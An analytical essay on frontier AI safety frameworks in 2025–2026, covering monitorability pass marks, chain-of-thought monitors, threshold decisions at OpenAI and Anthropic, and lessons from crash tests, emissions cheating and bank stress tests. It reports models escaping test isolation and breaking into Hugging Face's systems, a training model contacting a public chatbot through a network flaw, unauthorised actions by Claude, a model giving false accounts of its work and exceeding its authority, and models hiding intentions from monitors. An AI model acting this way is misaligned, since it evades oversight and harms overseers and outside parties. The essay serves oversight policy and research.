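On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Engineers can often use what they know about one engine to assess a slightly larger one, but a slightly better AI model may be able to do something no earlier model could.

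The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers would penalise models for exploiting their tests and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. A live monitor could pause a run automatically. Automated graders would not see the chain of thought, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions. Developers would also track how often a model recognises tests and set levels at which training must stop. That rule could backfire if a company trained its model not to mention tests, which would lower the measured rate without making the tests more realistic.

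The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, when the company knows least about a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on isolated computing environments without live internet access. A safety case for training therefore depends heavily on monitorability, which declined in Astra.

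### A pass mark for monitorability

OpenAI has promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Astra's system card gives no figure for that limit, and Pachocki's essay sets no pass mark either. If companies agreed to require a g-mean² of at least 0.9, a monitor that caught 90% of bad cases with no false alarms would pass, and so would one that caught 99% but wrongly flagged 9% of honest work. A usable pass mark would need both a minimum catch rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, based on how many alarms staff can review and how much undetected harm is tolerable.

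It would also have to specify the monitor, because a stronger monitor raises the score without any change in the model. Testers would use the same monitor on every model to compare companies fairly. To judge whether a particular model is safe, they would use the monitor its developer will run, with the same access to the model's reasoning and the same computing budget. The length of the model's reasoning also has to match real use, so that a company can't pass by testing a model at its highest setting and then selling it at a lower one.

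An average over many tests can hide a serious gap. If a monitor scored 0.95 on nine kinds of misbehaviour and 0.20 on sabotage, its average would be 0.875. OpenAI's 2025 models were generally easy to monitor but did very badly on one test of sycophancy. A rule would need to set a minimum score for each dangerous behaviour, including when the model is trying to avoid detection, and require enough data to show that the monitor meets it. By the 3/n rule, showing that a monitor catches at least 99% of sabotage attempts takes about 300 varied attempts with no misses, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000.

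Companies would then have to run comparable tests. Guan and colleagues have released most of OpenAI's test data and the scoring code for other developers to use, though some tests rely on private data. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and found no single broad safety protocol used consistently across leading models. Outside testers would also need to read the full chain of thought, which companies don't always allow. Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

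The same tests could be used to evaluate a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, because they measure how well a monitor can predict what a model did, whatever information the monitor uses. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activity inside the network, and suggests using its evaluations to compare such methods. If an internal monitor caught the same sabotage attempts with fewer false alarms, it could replace the chain-of-thought monitor under the same rule.

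The timing of the tests is harder to fix. Pachocki's limit applies to a base model immediately after pretraining, but a developer can measure how well monitors follow a model's work only after training it to reason and act. A company asking to go past the limit would have to rely on tests of the previous model, and monitorability can fall substantially from one model to the next, as it did with Astra. The pass mark would need a margin for such a fall, and the company would have to test the new model in isolation before using it for research. OpenAI's published monitorability scores for a series of its models from o1 to Astra would help in choosing the margin, but the next fall could be larger than any so far.

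## What happened when AI companies reached their own thresholds

Frontier developers have voluntarily been testing the threshold rule since 2023. In 2025, their models began to reach the levels at which their safety frameworks called for stronger safeguards. Each company set its own thresholds and judged its own results.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that such policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and an intention to bring out a model's full ability during tests. The policies also include procedures for changing them, which later proved important.

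Anthropic's framework has AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at higher levels. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's and OpenAI's threshold decisions are the best documented.

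OpenAI applied the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* to its 2026 models. The framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets no probability at which the risk of such harm becomes unacceptable. Before deploying a model that reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal group of company leaders recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

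The most precise threshold is OpenAI's for self-improvement. A model is Critical if it makes a generational improvement possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. A company that waited three months to confirm this would already have produced about three new generations. OpenAI therefore adds an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is much harder to define.

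The table lists the main decisions up to November 2026. As far as the public record shows, none followed automatically from a score the company had set in advance.

| Date | Decision | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4 stricter protections | Tests and expert judgement |
| February 2026 | Anthropic weakens its promise to delay dangerous models | Competition |
| February 2026 | OpenAI first treats a model as High in cybersecurity | Judgement, as a precaution |
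| July–August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Incidents, and at OpenAI also early results for Astra |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and restricts its hacking abilities | Benchmarks and expert judgement |
| September 2026 | OpenAI stops much of the work with its most capable models | An incident |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of behaviour, and judgement |
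| November 2026 | Anthropic postpones its next pretraining run | Executives' judgement |

### Claude Opus 4 and the next level up

In May 2025 Anthropic's evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. The company released it with ASL-3 protections, which none of its earlier models had triggered. In this case the framework did much of what its supporters had hoped, since Anthropic accepted extra restrictions without waiting for proof of danger.

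In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next safety level, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released an ASL-3 model without keeping that promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, under which ASLs referred to sets of safety measures. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model was nearing the next level, and that these were still missing.

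Anthropic has a fair defence on timing, because it made the change seven months before Opus 4 appeared and discussed it in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website. But it announced that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4 protections without having published warning signs, so outsiders could not tell which test result would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

### The end of the promise to pause

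Anthropic's original policy committed it to delay a model that it could not make safe. In February 2026 it published version 3.0, which made the commitment depend on its rivals. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic will now delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a "significant lead". The new policy also introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, sets of goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

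No test result prompted this change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Tech Trenches, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). He believes the world is no safer if one company stops while the others carry on.

OpenAI had already made its own exception. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 framework the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Together, the two exceptions could expose the public to two dangerous models without either company breaking its policy. If both companies had equally dangerous models and neither led, Anthropic could release its model because it had no lead, and OpenAI could then release its own because Anthropic had released one.

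Anthropic still exercised restraint after the rewrite. According to The Next Web's timeline of the company's year, it later withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for a coordinated slowdown across the industry, and then released the model anyway. After February, however, such restraint depended more on what the company's leaders thought of the competition.

### The Hugging Face incident and the summer pauses

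In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with safeguards reduced so that the tests would show everything the models could do. The models got past the controls that isolated them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

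OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so its framework had not required a halt. The incident also exposed a danger in threshold rules. To find out whether a model has reached a dangerous level, testers must first remove some of the protections that would contain it.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared each type of work separately. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitored what it considered its riskiest work but not every run that used tools. The wider monitoring introduced afterwards adds roughly 20% to the computing cost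 of the work it covers.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the incident and because of early evidence that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026) reports that the company insisted the stricter measures were not solely a response to the Hugging Face incident. The order of events suggests that the incident mattered more, at least for the emergency stop, because OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only in early August.

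Anthropic's pause had a similar cause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The models involved were also being tested without their normal safeguards, and in one case someone had misconfigured an outside testing environment. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Part of the return to normal therefore depended on a condition fixed in advance, although an incident had started the pause.

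OpenAI had to stop again in September. On the 20th, a research model in training that was supposed to be working offline exploited a flaw in the network's address system and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had top priority, staff missed that deadline even though the monitor had met its own target.

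OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. The site also reports that OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. This should make the last step considerably faster, though someone still has to decide to give the command.

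### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity in February 2026. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

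On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes new controls, including isolated test environments and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. The company paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet those controls.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence behind the final rating on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack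 a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It took control of the computer through the browser, and on the operating system it raised its access from ordinary user to administrator.

A benchmark limit would not have settled whether the threshold had been reached. A perfect score on ExploitBench might have come partly from memory, and the published threshold contains no score to compare it with. Somebody had to judge whether success against the systems tested counted as success against "many". OpenAI took the stricter view even though this put it at some disadvantage, but a less cautious company could have waited for more examples under the same wording.

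It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development. The framework requires a halt only until the company has specified Critical safeguards. By the time OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical, it had decided that its safeguards were sufficient, so on a literal reading the duty to halt never took effect. On a more cautious reading, a company that can't rule out the Critical level should act as though its model has reached it. OpenAI would then have had to stop all development of Astra on 7 August unless it had already specified the safeguards. Instead it continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Both readings fit the text, so outsiders can't show whether OpenAI kept its promise.

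The standard for sufficient safeguards was also undefined. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both are large improvements, and OpenAI has other defences besides refusals. But the company had not announced beforehand that, say, a 90% refusal rate would be enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already criticised it for leaving unclear what level of assurance against misuse would suffice.

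OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a staged release, first to selected organisations and within days to paying customers. Only a small group of testers could use the model's strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this restriction would also block some legitimate work by people trying to fix their own systems. The threshold therefore delayed the release by weeks and changed who could use the model and for what.

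Who carried out the assessment is partly in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in Astra than in the previous model. Astra sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it continued with tasks beyond its authority without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

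This is the clearest case here of a company withholding a finished model because of its own test results. OpenAI has said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the incident of 20 September, but the company was under so much scrutiny that it had more reason than usual to be careful.

However, the bar concerned the model's conduct, while the levels in the Preparedness Framework concern dangerous abilities. Astra had passed the highest of those levels for hacking and gone on sale. Its successor failed on honesty and obedience and was not put on sale. Jain described a trade-off with "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. The new model gave up less often, and the same persistence may have made it more likely to exceed its instructions. A developer that tested only how many tasks the model finished could easily have counted that persistence as progress.

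OpenAI stopped the release but continued development. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the decline while refining the underlying model. By November, the company's perplexity plot included GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic's delay

Nine months after weakening its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The company had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before training. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than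 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, many of which presumably existed while it trained earlier models.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security work once it has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks for a full evaluation, so 14 days allows about one round of tests and leaves little time to act on a bad result.

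If time horizons double every four months, a six-week delay gives up about a third of a doubling. Amodei considers this a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He also presents Anthropic's measures as evidence that it believes in the laws he proposes, so the decision had a political purpose as well as a technical one. That doesn't make the security work less useful. But outsiders can check the starting date much more easily than whether Anthropic has met its new standards, and the delay could end on schedule and still be too short.

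### How outsiders grade the frameworks

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with a quotation from the company's framework and a reason. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

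They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" came to 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The governance gap is the hardest to excuse because companies in other industries have long known how to appoint a risk officer or involve internal auditors, while nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks well. Seven of the twelve AI companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

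Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, and a company with a vague document may behave well in practice. They concede that the scoring is partly subjective and that they assessed whether a commitment existed more than how good it was. Their standard comes from a 2025 paper whose lead author also worked on the grading, so a critic could reject both the standard and the scores. The grades predate Anthropic's February rewrite. The standard requires companies to commit to pausing if they can't control a risk, so the new exception would probably count against Anthropic.

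The law may discourage companies from making clearer promises in these documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or using vaguer terms. OpenAI now describes its practices in two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties such as those under the EU's AI Act. The *Preparedness Framework*, which the company still uses and revises, covers its own approach, including where it goes further than the law requires.

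### Is revision a strength or a weakness?

Companies argue that they can't set fixed rules in advance for a technology they don't yet understand. Events in 2026 partly support this argument. A hacking benchmark became much less useful when a model scored 100%. The incidents that led to the largest pauses involved weaknesses in the environments where models were being tested or trained, which no capability score would have revealed. When OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, much of the document dated from 2023, and a company that had followed its original text exactly might have ignored what it had learned since.

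Amodei makes a broader case for discretion. He thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He claims the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that rivals copy its good practices once they attract recruits and customers. Both companies slowed down in the summer, which is consistent with this, although the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's own breaches gave each of them a more immediate reason.

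Critics reply that a promise is of little use if the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive. Tech Trenches accepts Kaplan's argument about competition but objects that Anthropic replaced a line that could have prevented a release with "one that documents it". Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure their risk against their competitors', they could all lower their standards together without any one of them appearing reckless.

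The critics are right that the frameworks did not bind the companies much. Company leaders made some costly and apparently sensible decisions, but they could have decided differently without clearly breaking a rule. Still, as the companies argue, a rigid numerical threshold would have been a poor substitute for this discretion in several cases. Companies could keep the freedom to revise their rules and still make their promises more credible if stricter rules applied at once and looser ones applied only to models whose training had not yet begun. In February, Anthropic could still have abandoned its promise to pause, but the old rule would have continued to cover the models it was already training.

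## Tests of cars and banks

AI companies have mostly graded themselves, while carmakers and banks have faced outside tests for years. Some of those tests changed how firms behaved. But cars that polluted far beyond the legal limit did well on others, as did banks that needed rescuing within months.

### How a crash test works

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by insurers, began rating cars in 1995. It buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't supply a specially strengthened one. IIHS's *About our tests* describes its original procedure, the moderate overlap test. A car with a dummy in the driver's seat hits a barrier with a crushable aluminium face at 40 miles an hour. The barrier overlaps 40% of the car's width, on the driver's side.

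Engineers measure how far the wreckage has pushed into the cabin. Sensors in the dummy record the stress on its head, neck, chest and legs, which indicates how likely each kind of injury would be. Greasepaint on the dummy marks where it touched the car, and high-speed film shows how it moved. A near miss can count against the car, because a slightly taller or shorter person might have been hurt. The engineers combine all this into a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

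The American government has run a different test since the late 1970s. It crashes the whole front of the car into a rigid barrier at 35 miles an hour, which is harder on seat belts and airbags but easier on the car's structure. A car can do well on one test and badly on the other.

For roofs, IIHS used a single number. A machine slowly pushed a metal plate into one side of the roof, and engineers recorded the highest force before the roof had caved in by five inches:

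strength-to-weight ratio = peak force / weight of the car

A good rating required a ratio of at least 4, and anything below 2.5 was rated poor. IIHS dropped the test in 2022, when nearly all cars were passing and a federal standard required about the same strength.

### Whether ratings predict deaths

Comparing death rates between car models is misleading, because a fast car popular with young men will have many fatal crashes however well it is designed. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, avoided this problem by studying pairs of cars that had hit each other head-on, since it hardly matters after impact which driver had been more careful. He found 396 such collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and the government had tested both models or near-identical ones.

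In 125 of them, one car had done worse than the other on chest forces in the test. From the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex, Kahane expected 68.2 deaths in the worse cars and 77.6 in the better ones. The real numbers were 80 and 74. The relative risk in the better cars was therefore

(74 / 77.6) / (80 / 68.2) ≈ 0.81

or 19% lower. With a score that combined all the measurements, the difference was 20–25%.

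Forces on the dummy's thighs also predicted deaths, although leg injuries alone rarely kill. Kahane thought this was probably because well-designed cars tend to do well on every measurement. Thigh forces could therefore indicate a car's general quality, but because of Goodhart's law, only if nobody padded the dashboard just to lower them.

Later researchers found larger differences for most, but not all, other tests. Teoh and Lund studied the side test that IIHS introduced in 2003 (*IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, 2011). Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues in Sweden compared cars by their star ratings in the European programme (*Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*).

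| Test | Comparison | Lower risk of death with the better rating |
|---|---|---|
| US government, full width | Good and poor scores, head-on crashes | 20–25% |
| IIHS moderate overlap | Good and poor, head-on crashes between similar cars | 46% |
| IIHS side | Good and poor, left-side crashes | 70% |
| Euro NCAP | Five stars and two stars, two-car crashes | 40% |
| IIHS small overlap, driver's side | Good and poor, all frontal crashes | 12% |

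These estimates are imprecise. For the moderate overlap test, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) gave an early estimate of 74% lower odds of death, with a confidence interval from 28% to 91%. *Highway Safety*, a 1995 report by Congress's audit office (GAO), questioned whether the government's test gave consistent results and pointed out that it applied only to frontal collisions. Many of the favourable studies come from the organisations that run the tests. But they compare the ratings with real deaths, and they find an effect in the same direction in the United States and Sweden and in several kinds of crash.

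### The small-overlap test

By the 2013 model year, virtually every car had a good rating in the moderate overlap test, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. People were still dying in those cars, so researchers studied how. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings involved only the front corner. In such a crash, the tree or other vehicle misses the main crush zones in the middle half of the front end, so the force goes straight into the wheel and footwell.

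In August 2012 IIHS therefore introduced a test in which only 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier. It first tested eleven luxury and near-luxury models. Claims Journal (2012) lists two with good ratings, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. The Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4 were among those rated poor.

Carmakers had a commercial reason to respond. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, found that sales of the Volvo S60, one of the two cars rated good, rose 41% from the week before the announcement to the week after. But the week before was slow. Compared with late July, S60 sales rose about 16%, while sales of all Volvos fell about 10%. The rating probably helped Volvo, but two or three weeks of sales figures are too little to measure by how much.

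Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. But IIHS had crashed only the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating in these tests. Three others were acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened.

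Engineers could see some of the differences once they removed the bumper covers. They could not see others, probably because the carmaker had used stronger or slightly thicker metal on one side only. This was not simply cheating, because IIHS had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. The asymmetry is also unusually good evidence that the test caused the redesigns, since both sides should have improved if carmakers had just been getting better at safety in general.

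As a check, the engineers repeated the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, and many models are sold in both markets. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so carmakers were under no pressure to protect the passenger in such crashes. IIHS started rating the passenger's side in 2017 and soon made it a condition of its top award. In April 2018, FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reported good passenger-side ratings for five of seven small SUVs in a new round of tests.

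Drivers benefited, but less than the improvement in ratings suggests. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that the share of tested vehicles with a good rating rose from about 10% to nearly 100%. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that drivers of cars with a good rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. For cars with an acceptable rating, the reduction was 11%. Crash records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the 12% is an average over all frontal crashes. If a quarter of the deaths came from small-overlap crashes and the redesigns didn't affect the rest, the reduction in small-overlap deaths would be 48%.

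IIHS has continued to make its tests harder. Its side test now uses a 4,200-pound barrier at 37 miles an hour, up from 3,300 pounds at 31. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the new barrier carries about 80% more energy. IIHS made the change because people were still dying in side crashes more severe than the old test (IIHS, 2025). In 2022 it also added a back-seat dummy to the moderate overlap test, after finding that protection there had fallen behind.

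### The laboratory and the road

Official tests of fuel consumption and exhaust emissions take place in a laboratory. The car sits on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds. This makes the results easy to compare, but it also means engineers know in advance exactly what the car will have to do.

*From Laboratory to Road* (2019), a report by the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, used data from about 1.3 million European cars to compare official laboratory figures for carbon dioxide with the fuel that drivers actually used. Real emissions were about 8% above the official figure for cars from 2001 and 39% above it for cars from 2017. Because the gap grew, the official figures also overstated how much emissions improved over time. If the official average fell by 30%, from 170 grams per kilometre to 119, these gaps would mean that real emissions fell by only 10%, from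 184 grams to 165.

Much of this was legal, because Europe's old test procedure gave carmakers plenty of freedom in how they prepared their cars. In September 2017, Europe began replacing it with a more realistic one, which ICCT expected to cut the gap roughly in half, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). ICCT's Peter Mock warned that the new test also had loopholes and that the gap could grow again without on-road checks. Regulators now also have fuel meters inside the cars, and ICCT later used readings from about eight million cars registered between 2021 and 2023, a better sample than a laboratory could produce.

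Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. During a test, a car on rollers follows prescribed speeds while nobody turns the wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road. When the software detected a test, it turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, from model years 2009 to 2016.

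The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had plenty of warning that a company might do this. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) lists accusations against carmakers and engine makers going back to 1973, when Volkswagen itself was among the accused. The agency required manufacturers to test cars again after production, and it tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Neither check revealed Volkswagen's defeat devices. *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* (ICCT) credits independent American tests of cars already on the road with keeping the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption smaller than Europe's. Such checks can catch a car that has deteriorated or differs from the one the company submitted, but if they repeat the same test, they can't catch software that recognises it.

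The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted heavily on the road. It paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars during ordinary driving in America, where it expected stricter rules to have produced cleaner cars. Two of them, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, emitted far more than they had in the laboratory. The third, a BMW X5, met its targets, which suggested that the rules were achievable and the measuring equipment was sound. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall. In September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation, it admitted that it had designed the software to cheat emissions tests, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air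 Act Violations*.

Within a week of accusing Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software and warned manufacturers to expect additional tests. Europe required road tests of nitrogen oxide emissions for new models from September 2017, though it initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of settlements with car owners and regulators.

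### How a bank stress test works

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its shareholders if it sold everything and paid its debts. When borrowers default, the losses come out of capital first. Regulators compare the capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe bond. In a stress test, they assume a severe recession, project the bank's losses and earnings, and calculate

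ratio after the shock = (capital + earnings − losses) / risk-weighted assets

Suppose a bank has capital of 40 billion and risk-weighted assets of 500 billion, a ratio of 8%. In the assumed recession it loses 30 billion and earns 15 billion, so its capital falls to 25 billion and its ratio to 5%. If the pass mark is 6%, the bank must raise 5 billion. But if the projected losses are a fifth lower, at 24 billion, the ratio is 6.2% and the bank passes. The result depends on a judgement about losses, even though the pass mark is public and exact.

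In early 2009, investors could not tell which American banks were insolvent, so they were reluctant to lend to any of them. The Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest. A year later the Committee of European Banking Supervisors coordinated a similar test in Europe, and its successor, the European Banking Authority, ran another in 2011.

| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
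|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Assumed shock | Economy shrinks 3.3% in 2009, and unemployment averages 10.3% in 2010 | Growth over two years 3 percentage points below forecast | Growth over two years 4 percentage points below forecast |
| Pass mark | 6% for Tier 1 capital, 4% for its common-share part | 6% for Tier 1 capital | 5% for a narrower "core" Tier 1 |
| Banks below it | 10 | 7 | 8 |
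| Capital they lacked | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |

The American regulators projected losses of about $600 billion and published the result for each bank. The banks made the first estimates, but supervisors compared them with one another and with their own loss rates, and changed those they did not believe. The ten banks that needed more capital had a month to present a plan for raising it and six months to carry it out. The Treasury would supply whatever private investors did not. Of the ten, only the car-loan company GMAC needed new government capital.

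The assumed recession was not very extreme. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the 8.9% that the regulators had assumed. The government had also promised not to let these 19 banks collapse, which may have calmed investors as much as the test did. But the test established how much capital each bank needed, which made the promise more believable and probably cheaper to keep.

### Why the European tests failed

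The European exercise of 2010 had the same 6% pass mark for Tier 1 capital, so a lenient pass mark doesn't explain the difference. The main weakness was in the losses it assumed. Investors most feared that Greece and other governments would not repay their bonds. The test assumed a fall in the price of those bonds but applied it only to the ones banks held for trading, and banks held most of them to maturity. National supervisors, who had their own banks and governments to protect, oversaw much of the work.

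Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed in July 2010. In November, Ireland needed an international rescue of €85 billion, largely because of its banks, and in December the state took control of Allied Irish.

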